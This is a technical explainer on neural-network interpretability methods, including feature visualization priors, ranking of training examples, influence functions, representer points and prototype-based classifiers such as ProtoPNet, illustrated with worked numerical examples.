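Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, use a stricter but still simple prior. Besides its strength, or magnitude, each wave in an image has a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. Their method, MACO, sets every magnitude to its average over real photographs and lets the search change only the phases:

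φ* = arg max E[S(τ(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ})))].

Here r is the fixed list of magnitudes, φ is the list of phases, F⁻¹ turns waves back into pixels, τ is a random transformation and S is the score. The E means the search maximizes the average score over these transformations.

This design had two motivations. First, experiments on human vision suggest that people recognize objects mainly from phase. Second, Fel and colleagues found that for a vision transformer, the frequency-space search of *Feature Visualization*, which they call the Fourier method, produced images with far more fine detail than real photographs. They had not seen this in older networks.

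MACO produced images closer to real photographs of the class than the Fourier method did on all three networks tested, two vision transformers and a large convolutional network. Six other classifiers recognized the intended class in 48 to 97 percent of MACO's images and 20 to 64 percent of the Fourier images, depending on the networks involved.

Producing images that other networks recognize is an odd goal for a method meant to explain one network. If that network had a fault the other six lacked, they might well fail to recognize an image that showed it clearly.

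They also removed parts of each method to see what changed. The MACO rows below show results without an optional mask that hides areas the search barely altered. Lower values in the last two columns mean more realistic images.

| Version | Logit | Distance from real images of the class | Difference from the set of real images (FID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO with random crops and noise | 5.05 | 617.9 | 208.1 |
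| MACO with noise only | 8.18 | 680.1 | 299.2 |
| MACO without either | 11.7 | 707.3 | 324.5 |
| Fourier method with transformations | 3.22 | 673.3 | 259.0 |
| Fourier method without transformations | 12.4 | 735.9 | 312.5 |

Within each method, more realistic images had lower logits, as the trade-off would suggest. But MACO with both transformations scored better than the full Fourier method on all three measures, so a better prior can improve realism without lowering the logit.

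MACO still rules out some inputs. The row of pixels 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 is an average brightness plus a strong wave of the finest kind. MACO could not produce it, because real photographs contain little of that wave. If a network relied on such a pattern, MACO would show something else. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that revealing a spurious feature may require an image whose frequencies are unlike those of real photographs, and that such an image might score worse on their measures.

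Natural frequencies also don't ensure that the image contains the features the network uses. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, used MACO to maximize the units that contributed most to a prediction. Accuracy on the resulting images was 92 percent for ResNet-50 but only 11 percent for a vision transformer. When they maximized features from a sparse autoencoder instead, the transformer's accuracy rose to 99 percent, while ResNet-50's fell to 83 percent. For the transformer, the choice of what to maximize mattered more than the prior.

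### Matching the activations of real photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts the image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real reference photographs, instead of maximizing the activation. The references for a class are random photographs of that class, and those for a hidden unit are the patches of training photographs that activate it most.

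VITAL compares the generated image with reference photographs by sorting the activations in each channel. Suppose a channel has activations 5, 1, 4, 2 at four positions in the generated image, and 0, 3, 1, 0 in a reference photograph. VITAL assigns the highest reference value to the position with the highest generated value, the second highest to the second highest, and so on. The targets are then 3, 0, 1, 0, and the loss is the average squared difference between the generated activations and these targets, 4.5. With several reference photographs, VITAL first averages their sorted values. The full objective sums this loss over channels and layers and adds small penalties on total variation and image length.

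This discourages the repeated fragments common in optimal inputs. If real dog photographs activate an "eye" channel in two places, an image with twenty eyes has too many high values in that channel. But the sorting ignores where the values occur, which may partly explain why VITAL, like the other methods, still has difficulty with complex spatial arrangements.

Matching activations alone would also copy features that merely accompany the class. For hidden units, Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much it contributed to the chosen unit. In one example, the chosen unit responds to an animal's ear in a photograph. A background channel is also highly active but has little relevance to that unit, so the weighting keeps the background out of the generated image.

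The VITAL paper compares its method with MACO, the Fourier method and DeepInversion, another method that matches activation statistics, on five large image classifiers. It reports that VITAL produced more understandable images across these networks, especially the more complex ones. VITAL took about 40 seconds to generate a class image, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO.

VITAL's basic objective for classes has no term for the class's logit, so it can miss faults in a network. If the network also labeled some strange pattern "dumbbell", and that pattern never appeared in the reference photographs, nothing in the objective would push the image towards it. VITAL is better suited to showing how a network represents the photographs it is supposed to recognize than to finding such faults.

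### Sampling from a diffusion model

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object to looking for a single best image at all. In a space with many dimensions, the highest point of a distribution can be very unlike typical samples from it, as with the code of 128 zeros. They therefore look for a distribution of images whose average activation reaches a chosen level and which otherwise departs as little as possible from natural images. They measure the departure with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The solution is

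q(x) = p(x) · exp(β s(x)) / Z,

where p(x) is the distribution of natural images, s(x) is the activation, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. At β = 0 these are ordinary natural images, and a larger β favors higher activations. If s(x) is log p(class | x) and β is 1, then q(x) is p(x | class), the same quantity as in the Bayes derivation. The difference is that Zhou and colleagues draw samples from it and don't search for its maximum.

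The sampler uses a diffusion model, an image generator that starts with noise and removes it gradually. At each step, the model estimates the finished image. The sampler then calculates how to change the current noisy image so that the estimate activates the chosen feature more strongly, and makes a small change in that direction.

They tested this on 100 randomly chosen features of DINOv3, a large image network, using a variant of a sparse autoencoder to find the features. They adjusted each method to reach similar activations, which makes the comparison fairer:

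| Method | Average activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.423 | 4.49 |
| DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt | 15.34 | 0.326 | 6.75 |
| Diffusion sampling | 16.20 | 0.579 | 6.78 |

QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic measures of image quality that give better-looking images higher scores. A method built on a strong model of natural images should score well on both, so high scores are weak evidence that a viewer learns what the feature responds to. Raters in a small blinded study also favored the new method.

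Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests why a similar activation isn't enough. They added a second term that rewarded agreement with a fixed text description. As they increased its influence, the content of the images changed substantially, even though they kept the feature's activation between about 16 and 18. They use this result to argue against mixing in an outside task. But a model of natural images also selects among inputs that activate the feature about equally, and a viewer sees only the ones it selects. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their prior may favor natural-looking images and miss unnatural evidence that the network relies on.

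## How are the best-fitting training examples found?

A training example is already real data, so finding the best-fitting one needs no prior. Each example is given a score, and the examples are ranked by that score. Different scores are commonly used to find the examples that activate a unit most, a few that represent a class, those that resemble a given input, or those that contributed to a given prediction.

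### Ranking by activation

The simplest measure is the one that activation maximization uses. For a unit with activation h(x) and a dataset D, the best-fitting example is

x* = arg max h(x), over all x in D.

Finding the best-fitting examples for a logit takes one pass through the data. A channel has an activation at every position in the image, so we must also choose how to combine these into one score. Suppose a channel's activations at four positions are 9, 0, 0, 0 in one photograph and 4, 4, 4, 4 in another. The first photograph ranks higher by maximum activation, which favors a single clear instance of a pattern. The second ranks higher by average activation, which favors photographs with the pattern in many places.

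In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) showed the nine strongest activations for each channel instead of only the strongest, so that viewers could see how much the pattern varies. They ranked photographs held out from training, since the calculation works on any dataset.

Beside each image patch, they placed a reconstruction of the pattern that caused the activation. To make it, they kept the chosen activation, set the others in its layer to zero, and worked back to the pixels layer by layer. Where the network had kept only the largest value in a small region, they returned that value to its original position. They then replaced negative values with zero and applied the layer's weights in reverse.

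The reconstructions help when photographs contain several things, like the dog with the tennis ball. For one channel, the nine patches seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed that the channel responded to the grass behind the objects.

### Why the top examples can mislead

The top examples cover only a small part of what a unit does. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set the activation of each channel of ResNet-50 to zero, one channel at a time. They recorded how this changed the network's accuracy and its loss, the measure of error that training reduces, on each of 50,000 photographs. They added up the absolute changes, starting with the photographs that activated the channel most.

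| Photographs included | Share of all photographs | Share of the channel's total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.03% | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Top 1,000 | 2% | 10.2% |
| Top 5,000 | 10% | 31.4% |
| Top 25,000 | 50% | 77.5% |

Each of the top 15 photographs matters about nine times as much as an average one, so it makes sense to look at them first. But together they account for very little of the total. The total includes every small change, helpful or harmful, so some of the rest may be noise.

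The photographs that activate a channel most strongly don't always show everything it responds to. Oikarinen and Weng found a channel that responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so someone who saw only the top photographs would miss the dogs. Another channel responds to different kinds of birds at different activation levels, so its top photographs give roughly the right idea.

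Oikarinen and Weng describe a channel as a weighted sum of concepts, fitted to photographs from the whole range of activations. The description of the snow channel starts with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. The predicted activation for a photograph is the sum of each weight times the probability that its concept appears in the photograph, so the description can be tested on new photographs.

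*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) found that the labels automatically assigned to a unit also change with the range of activations examined. A layer that seems impossible to interpret at its highest activations can therefore still be interpretable at lower ones.

A feature can also influence a class without appearing in the class's top examples. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, trained a small network to classify white shapes as squares, ovals or hearts. In about 60 percent of the training images, a shape's position matched its class, with squares on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right.

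The six images with the highest "square" logit all showed large squares, with no tendency to appear on the left. The researchers then picked six images at random from those with a logit near zero. Three showed other shapes on the left, one showed a square on the left, and two showed squares elsewhere. Presumably the shape of a large square provides so much evidence that position hardly matters, while a little extra evidence from position can decide the sign of a logit near zero. Twelve images are a small sample, though, and the researchers knew which bias they were looking for.

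The examples found also depend on the dataset searched. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most activated single neurons in BERT, an early language model. For one neuron, the top sentences from a collection of online questions were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia passages described events on particular dates, and those from novels described characters taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

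In a study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, two people looked for patterns in the ten sentences that most activated each of 25 BERT neurons, with each set of ten drawn from one of four datasets. Both found a pattern in 80 percent of these sets, compared with 14 percent of sets of random sentences. But they also found one in 82 percent of the sets that most activated a random combination of neurons. A clear theme is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has a special role. The researchers suggest that BERT represents similar sentences close together, so the sentences that most activate almost any neuron or combination of neurons tend to have something in common. They recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets.

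A neuron's depth may matter too. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method that summarizes the texts that strongly activate a neuron and uses the summary to predict when the neuron will activate. The predictions were accurate for early layers but gradually got worse in later layers.

### Choosing a small set that represents a class

The nine highest-scoring photographs of a class may be nearly identical. *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) proposed MMD-critic, which selects prototypes as a set. It also selects "criticisms", examples that the prototypes represent poorly.

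The method needs a kernel, a function k(a, b) that measures the similarity of two examples. A common choice for numbers is exp(−(a − b)²), which is 1 for identical numbers and falls quickly towards zero as they move apart. Jitkrittum (2017), in lecture slides on the paper, gives the score of a set S of m prototypes chosen from n examples as

J(S) = 2/(nm) · Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − 1/m² · Σⱼ Σₗ k(xⱼ, xₗ).

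Here i runs over all the examples, and j and l run over the prototypes. The first term raises the score when prototypes are similar to many examples, and the second lowers it when prototypes are similar to each other. The score equals a constant minus the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how much two sets differ, so a high score means the prototypes are distributed much like the data.

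Trying every possible set would take too long, so the method chooses examples greedily. At each step, it keeps the examples already chosen and adds the one that gives the highest score.

| Candidate | Score as the first prototype | Score if added to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.31 | 0.10 |
| 1 | −0.13 | already chosen |
| 2 | −0.31 | 0.10 |
| 10 | −0.50 | 0.18 |

The method picks 1 first because it is close to both 0 and 2. It then picks 10 because 0 and 2 are too similar to 1.

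The pair 0 and 2 has the same score as the pair 1 and 10, but the greedy method never considers it after choosing 1. A greedy search reaches at least 63 percent of the best possible score if adding an example never lowers the score and never helps a large set more than a small one. The first condition fails here because the empty set scores zero and the first prototype lowers the score to −0.13.

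To find criticisms, the method compares how similar an example is to the data with how similar it is to the prototypes:

f(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) · Σⱼ k(x, xⱼ).

Examples with a large positive or negative f(x) are candidates for criticisms, and an extra term favors criticisms that differ from one another.

With 1 as the only prototype, f is 0.25 at 10 and −0.02 at 0 and 2, so 10 is the criticism. If the user asks for two prototypes, 10 becomes a prototype and the criticism is then 0 or 2. Both have an f of 0.16, although neither is unusual. So whether an example counts as typical or atypical depends partly on how many prototypes the user requests.

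This calculation doesn't use a network, so the result describes only the data. To get prototypes relevant to a network, the entry *Prototypes* applies the method to the network's representations instead of the inputs.

This can change the result. Suppose a network's only hidden neuron computes 2 − x and replaces negative values with zero. The representations of 0, 1, 2 and 10 are then 2, 1, 0 and 0. The inputs 2 and 10 have the same representation, and MMD-critic picks one of them as the first prototype, with a score of 0.19. The number 10 is an outlier in the data, but its representation is typical.

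In the experiments that Jitkrittum reproduces, Kim and colleagues used raw pixels for handwritten digits and 2,048-number representations from a trained network for photographs of two dog breeds. The criticisms for the dogs included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. With a different network, the method might have selected other photographs.

MMD-critic also gives every prototype the same weight, so in the example 10 counts as much as 1, although 10 represents only one number. The entry *Prototypes* describes two later methods, ProtoGreedy and ProtoDash, that compute a weight for each prototype. With variable weights, the discrepancy is smallest when 1 has a weight of 0.43 and 10 has a weight of 0.25. ProtoDash is much faster than ProtoGreedy, and both work with a wider range of kernels than MMD-critic.

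*ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) selects examples by how easily an adversarial attack changes the network's decision. An example is a prototype if the network still classifies it correctly after ten steps of the attack, and a criticism if a single step changes the decision. This method uses the network directly, but an example that is hard to attack may just lie far from the decision boundary, and the rule doesn't prevent the prototypes from being nearly identical.

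### Finding the nearest neighbors of an input

To explain how a network processed one particular input, we can look for training examples with a similar representation. If r(x) is the representation of x at some layer, the nearest neighbor is the training example that minimizes

‖r(x) − r(xᵢ)‖.

Two other measures are common. The dot product r(x) · r(xᵢ) multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The cosine similarity treats the lists as vectors and divides their dot product by both vectors' lengths, so it depends only on their directions.

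The three measures can give three different answers. Take the query from the dumbbell example, with 0.8 parts metal and 2 parts arm, and add a photograph at (0.4, 1) to the training set:

| Training example (a, b) | Distance | Cosine similarity | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2.33 | 0.37 | 1.6 |
| (1, 2) | **0.20** | 0.997 | 4.8 |
| (0.5, 3) | 1.04 | 0.977 | **6.4** |
| (0.4, 1) | 1.08 | **1.000** | 2.3 |

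Distance selects (1, 2), which is close in both metal and arm. Cosine similarity selects (0.4, 1), which has the same ratio of metal to arm but half as much of each. The dot product selects (0.5, 3) mainly because its numbers are large.

The choice of layer matters too. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, tested this on six small datasets of images, texts and tables. They used three tests:

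- **Randomization:** They ranked the training examples using a trained network, then again using the same kind of network with random weights. If the rankings are similar, the measure reflects the data more than what the network learned.
- **Same class:** The most similar training example should belong to the class that the network predicted for the query.
- **Same subclass:** They merged the original classes at random into two large ones and trained the network to tell these apart. The most similar example should still come from the query's original class.

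These are the results for cosine similarity, averaged over the datasets and networks:

| What is compared | Randomization | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | Failed | 67% | 62% |
| Last hidden layer | Passed | 89% | 64% |
| All hidden layers together | Failed | 87% | 74% |

The last layer does well on classes because the network must separate them there. Separating cats from frogs matters less in that layer if both count as class A, and earlier layers probably preserve more of the difference. But using all the layers failed the randomization test, because the rankings from trained and random networks had a correlation above 0.7 on two datasets. A measure can therefore find examples that look convincing to people even if its results don't depend much on the network's training.

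For the last hidden layer, distance gave almost the same results as cosine similarity. The dot product did much worse, with 58 percent for classes and 28 percent for subclasses.

*Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* points out that even with a suitable layer and measure, the similarity value is hard to interpret. A distance of 0.20 means little unless we know how far apart the other examples are.

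### Splitting a prediction among training examples

An input's nearest neighbor among the training examples may have had almost no effect on training. In *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018) divide a network's prediction into contributions from the training examples, based on how the network was trained. They call the examples with the largest positive or negative contributions representer points.

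Let fᵢ be the representation of training example i at the last hidden layer, and let f be the representation of the query. If training penalizes the squared size of the last layer's weights, and the weights have settled at a point where the gradient is zero, then each logit of the query is

logit = Σᵢ αᵢ (fᵢ · f), with αᵢ = −(1/(2λn)) · ∂Lᵢ/∂(logit of example i).

Here Lᵢ is the loss on example i, n is the number of training examples and λ is the strength of the penalty.

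When the gradient is zero, the contributions to it from the weight penalty and the training examples cancel out. The last layer's weights are therefore a weighted sum of the examples' representations, Σᵢ αᵢ fᵢ. Multiplying this sum by f gives the formula.

For the usual classification loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to a class's logit is the predicted probability minus 1 for examples labeled with that class, and the predicted probability for other examples. So αᵢ is positive for members of the class and negative for the rest. It is close to zero when the network predicts the example's correct label with near certainty. An example therefore contributes most if it resembles the query and the network fits it poorly.

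In the dumbbell example, suppose that the photographs (2, 0) and (1, 2) have the label "dumbbell" and (0.5, 3) has the label "barbell". Weights of 1.15, 0.8 and −0.2 reproduce the original score, because

1.15 · (2, 0) + 0.8 · (1, 2) − 0.2 · (0.5, 3) = (3, 1).

The query's logit of 4.4 then divides as follows:

| Training example | Label | Dot product with the query | Weight α | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
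| (2, 0) | Dumbbell | 1.6 | 1.15 | 1.84 |
| (1, 2) | Dumbbell | 4.8 | 0.80 | 3.84 |
| (0.5, 3) | Barbell | 6.4 | −0.20 | −1.28 |

The first two photographs raise the logit, so Yeh and colleagues call them excitatory. The third is inhibitory because it lowers the logit, even though it has the largest dot product with the query. A nearest-neighbor search alone would not show that a similar example counted against the class.

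Other weights can produce the same classifier. With 0.75, 2 and −1, the sum is still (3, 1), but the contributions become 1.2, 9.6 and −6.4. The training loss determines which weights apply, so the decomposition depends on how the network was trained as well as on what it computes.

The formula requires a penalty that many finished networks were not trained with. Yeh and colleagues retrain only the last layer of these networks with the penalty, while keeping its outputs close to the original ones. In a test on a classifier for small photographs, the reconstructed and original outputs had a correlation of almost 1. But the method keeps the earlier layers' representations fixed, so it ignores any effect a training example had on those layers.

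One study used representer points to examine why a network mistook antelopes for deer. The network misclassified 15 of 181 antelope photographs, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training photographs were among those that most lowered the "antelope" logit. These four contained antelopes but had other labels, such as "zebra" or "elephant". This plausibly explains why the "antelope" logit was low, but not why the logit for "deer" in particular was higher.

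### Estimating the effect of removing an example

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate how a prediction would change if the network had been trained without a particular example. Retraining the network without each example in turn would measure this directly but is usually far too slow, so they use influence functions to estimate the change from the already trained network.

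Let g(z) be the gradient of the loss on example z with respect to the network's weights, and let H be the table of second derivatives of the average training loss. Removing z from n training examples changes the loss on the query by approximately

(1/n) · g(query)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z).

The gradient g(z) describes how z alone would change the weights. H⁻¹ adjusts this change for how sharply it would raise the loss on the other examples, and g(query) converts the adjusted change into a change in the query's loss. A positive result means that z helped with the query, because removing z would raise the query's loss.

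A model with one weight shows why the most influential training example need not be the one most similar to the query. The model predicts θx for an input x, and training sets θ to minimize the sum of squared errors on three examples, written as (input, correct output): (1, 1), (2, 2) and (10, 5). The best θ is 0.524, so the model predicts 0.524 for a query with input 1.

| Removed example | Distance from the query's input | Estimated change in prediction | Actual change after retraining |
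|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | −0.0045 | −0.0046 |
| (2, 2) | 1 | −0.018 | −0.019 |
| (10, 5) | 9 | +0.023 | +0.476 |

The first example has the same input as the query but hardly affects the prediction. The most distant example affects it most, because it largely determines the choice of θ.

The estimates in the table rank the three examples correctly, but the actual change for (10, 5) is about 20 times the estimate. The formula assumes that an example's weight in training changes only slightly, so it is less accurate when a dominant example is removed.

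A single training example usually matters less as the training set grows. Koh and Liang compared their estimates of influence with the results of actual retraining on images of handwritten digits. For a simple classifier with no hidden layers, the two matched closely. For a small convolutional network with 2,616 weights, the correlation was 0.86 over the 100 most influential examples, even though training had not fully converged. The result was encouraging, but the network was tiny even for 2017, and they continued training from the existing weights instead of starting again.

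They also compared two classifiers trained to distinguish dogs from fish, one that compared photographs by their pixels and one that used the representations of Inception v3, a large image network. In the pixel-based classifier, influence fell as the distance between photographs grew, and nearby fish mostly helped it classify a test photograph of a fish. In the Inception classifier, some of the most helpful training photographs were dogs whose representations were very different from that of the test fish. A photograph of a dog can help by improving the boundary between the two classes.

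The reverse also happens. In another test, a training image of a handwritten 7 made the classifier less likely to recognize a different 7, because the classifier treated the two as very different.

Influence functions can be slow and numerically unstable. Yeh and colleagues needed an average of 267 seconds to compute the influence of every training example on one test photograph. Their own method, representer points, took 0.1 seconds after a one-time retraining of about 7 seconds. For more than 30 percent of the test photographs, influence functions gave every training example an influence of zero. Yeh and colleagues attribute these zeros to the loss, which barely changes when the network is very confident. Representer points avoid this problem because they divide up the logit instead of the loss.

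### How the measures compare

Hanawa and colleagues also applied their three tests to influence functions and related measures. The simplest is the dot product of two gradients, g(query) · g(z). Another is their cosine similarity, which is high when training on z would push the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the query with its predicted label. Relative influence similarly adjusts an influence function to remove the effect of gradient size. All of these measures passed the randomization test.

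| Measure | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 37% | 31% |
| Relative influence | 78% | 66% |
| Dot product of gradients | 70% | 40% |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | 99.6% | 75% |

The influence function and the dot product of gradients did poorly because a few training examples have very large gradients. These examples ranked highest for many queries, regardless of the query's class. Showing the same few photographs for nearly every query explains little about any one decision. Dividing by the length of the gradient removes this effect.

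Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine similarity of gradients, which did best on both tests. But its result for classes was near-perfect partly because the gradient for a training example depends on the example's label, so the measure already includes the information that the test checks.

For a linear classifier, for example, the measure is the cosine similarity of the inputs multiplied by the cosine similarity of the prediction errors. The prediction error is the list of predicted probabilities minus a list with 1 for the labeled class and 0 for the others. With two classes, the cosine similarity of two errors is 1 if the labels match and −1 if they differ. If the inputs contain only positive numbers, such as pixel brightness values, the highest-ranked example therefore always has a matching label.

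The subclass test is more informative because its labels don't reveal the original classes. The cosine similarity of gradients reached 75 percent on this test, and the cosine similarity of all hidden layers reached 74 percent. This difference is much smaller than the variation between datasets and networks, so the gradient measure's main advantage over the hidden-layer measure is that it also passed the randomization test.

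Hanawa and colleagues designed the tests to evaluate explanations based on similar cases, so a low score doesn't show that influence functions are bad at estimating the effect of removing a training example. For example, a photograph of a dog that helped a network recognize a fish would fail the same-class test even if its estimated influence were correct.

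## How does a network classify by comparing inputs with learned prototypes?

A network with a prototype layer classifies an input by comparing it with learned prototypes, whereas an ordinary network doesn't use an input's nearest neighbors to compute its answer. The prototype layer stores each prototype as a list of numbers and measures how close the input's representation is to each one. It passes on only these measurements, so the class scores depend on the input only through them.

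### Comparing whole images

*Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes an early network of this kind for classifying handwritten digits. An autoencoder compresses each 28 × 28 pixel image into a code of 40 numbers and reconstructs the image from that code. The prototype layer holds 15 prototypes, each also a list of 40 numbers, and computes the squared distance from the code to each prototype. The last layer computes a logit for each class as a weighted sum of these distances.

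In the simplest version, each class has one prototype whose distance from the input is weighted by −1, so the network chooses the class with the nearest prototype. Li and colleagues instead learn the weights during training, so the distances to all 15 prototypes can affect the score of every class.

A prototype has the same format as a code, so the autoencoder's second half, the decoder, can turn it into a picture. To make sure the picture shows something like a real digit, the training loss has two terms in addition to the errors in classification and reconstruction:

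- **R₁** takes the squared distance from each prototype to the nearest training code and averages it over the prototypes. It draws prototypes towards real examples.
- **R₂** takes the squared distance from each training code to the nearest prototype and averages it over the examples. It makes the prototypes cover the data.

Suppose the codes are single numbers and the four training examples have codes 0, 1, 2 and 10. These are the values for three possible pairs of prototypes:

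| Prototypes | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | 4.5 | 6.75 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 20.75 |
| 1 and 10 | 0 | 0.5 |

Minimizing only R₁ could produce two copies of the same prototype, while minimizing only R₂ could produce a prototype that resembles no example. For instance, with a single prototype, R₂ is lowest when the prototype is at 3.25, the average of the four codes.

The network classified 99.22 percent of the test digits correctly, but handwritten digits are easy to classify and reconstruct. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) report in *This Looks Like That* that the decoder fails to produce realistic prototypes on natural photographs. They therefore designed ProtoPNet, which has no decoder and compares parts of images.

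### From patches to class scores

Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet to recognize 200 species of birds, with ten prototypes per species. It classifies a photograph as follows:

1. Convolutional layers turn the photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 patches and represent each patch by a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers.
2. The prototype layer computes the squared distance d from each of the 49 patches to each of the 2,000 prototypes.
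3. It converts each squared distance into a similarity, log((d + 1)/(d + ε)), where ε is a small constant.
4. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities.
5. The last layer multiplies the 2,000 remaining similarities by weights and adds them up to get a logit for each species.

With ε = 0.0001, the similarities are:

| Squared distance d | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.21 |
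| 0.1 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.10 |

A nearly exact match counts far more than a fairly close one, while differences between poor matches hardly matter. The network keeps only the highest similarity score for each prototype, so a bird's head can match a head prototype anywhere in the photograph, and a second matching patch adds nothing to the score.

In one example, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow has a similarity of 3.954 to a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 to a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species. With these weights, the two similarities together add 3.23 to the logit for the clay-colored sparrow and subtract 0.53 from the logit for Brewer's sparrow.

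### Training and projection

The first of ProtoPNet's three training stages adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes but keeps the last layer's weights fixed. Its loss combines the classification error with a cluster cost and a separation cost. The cluster cost is low if every training photograph has at least one patch close to a prototype of its own species. The separation cost is low if each photograph's patches are far from the prototypes of other species. A prototype of an ordinary black eye would raise the separation cost because photographs of many species contain a similar patch.

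The second stage is projection. It replaces each prototype with the closest patch representation from the training photographs of the same species:

p ← arg min ‖z − p‖, over all patches z from that species.

Suppose a prototype is at (0.4, 0.7), and the two nearest patches are at (0.5, 0.7) and (0.1, 0.9). Their squared distances are 0.01 and 0.13, so projection moves the prototype to (0.5, 0.7), the representation of a real patch. The network's designers can then show that patch to users.

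Moving the prototypes could change the network's predictions. Chen and colleagues proved that a correct prediction survives projection if the prototypes move only a little and the correct class's logit is far enough ahead. The required lead is

2m · log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)),

where m is the number of prototypes per class and δ, between 0 and 1, reflects how far the prototypes may move. For ten prototypes per class, the required lead is more than 13.8 even when δ is tiny. The bound is clearly loose, because prototypes that don't move can't change anything, but it means that the theorem protects only very confident predictions.

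The third stage adjusts only the last layer. A penalty pushes the weights that began at −0.5 towards zero, so the network relies mostly on a bird's similarity to its own species and less on its dissimilarity to others.

To display a match, ProtoPNet enlarges the 7 × 7 map of similarities to the size of the photograph. It then draws the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5 percent of values.

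### Shared prototypes, trees and channels

With ten prototypes per class, the total becomes large, and two species with the same wing stripe can't share a prototype for it. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) describes two methods that let classes share prototypes. ProtoPShare merges prototypes after training. ProtoPool gives each class several slots and learns which prototype from a common pool to put in each. Early in training, a slot mixes many prototypes, and by the end it settles on one.

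ProtoPool also changes the similarity score to the maximum over the patches minus the average. If a prototype's similarities at four positions are 5, 0, 0, 0, its score is 3.75, and if they are 5, 5, 5, 5, its score is zero. This favors prototypes that match one part of the bird over those that match the sky throughout the background.

ProtoTree replaces the last layer's weighted sum with a decision tree, so a user can follow a path of a few comparisons instead of adding up thousands of terms.

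PIP-Net treats each channel of the last convolutional layer as a prototype instead of storing separate prototype vectors. It applies softmax across the channels at each position, which encourages each patch to activate only one of them. Before learning the classes, the network trains on pairs of altered versions of the same patch and learns to activate the same channel for both. This should bring its measure of similarity closer to human judgment, because changes that leave the patch recognizable should not change the match. The last layer can use only positive weights, and training encourages it to use few of them.

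PIP-Net needs no projection, but its prototypes are not training patches. A user sees the training patches that best fit each channel. These patches illustrate the channel but are not used in the decision.

Other designs measure closeness differently. TesNet, for example, uses cosine similarity, and later work on ProtoPNeXt found that this change was the main reason for recent gains in accuracy. ProtoPFormer and ProtoViT adapted part prototypes to vision transformers.

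### The 2026 designs

*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel et al., 2026) starts with a trained classifier and leaves its image-processing layers unchanged. It learns a codebook of prototype vectors, typically with about ten times as many vectors as there are classes. Training assigns each patch representation to the codebook vector with the highest cosine similarity and moves that vector closer to the representation. A new last layer, again with no negative weights, then learns to classify images from the codebook matches.

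Janusz and colleagues describe these prototypes as grounded in the training data, which is true in a weaker sense than for ProtoPNet. The loss draws each prototype towards the average of the patches assigned to it, and nothing makes it equal to any one patch. For a photograph of a daisy, the training patches nearest to one prototype came from several classes.

*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes the prototypes before training, so that the network doesn't have to learn its representations and prototypes at the same time. Each class is assigned five channels. The network applies a softmax across all the channels at each position, takes each channel's highest value across positions, and scales the resulting vector to length 1. A class's logit is the negative distance from this vector to a fixed target, which has equal values in the class's own channels and zeros elsewhere.

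With two classes and two channels each, the first class's target is (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0). If the channels' highest values are (0.6, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1), their distance from this target after scaling is 0.35. For (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the distance is 0.68. An input that matches several parts of the object is therefore closer to the target than one with a single very strong match.

OPAL trains in a single stage with only the usual classification loss, but its prototypes are directions in the representation rather than examples. As with PIP-Net, the displayed patches show what a channel has learned to respond to.

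### Accuracy beside ordinary networks

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with the ordinary version of each network on cropped photographs of birds:

| Base network | Ordinary | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% |
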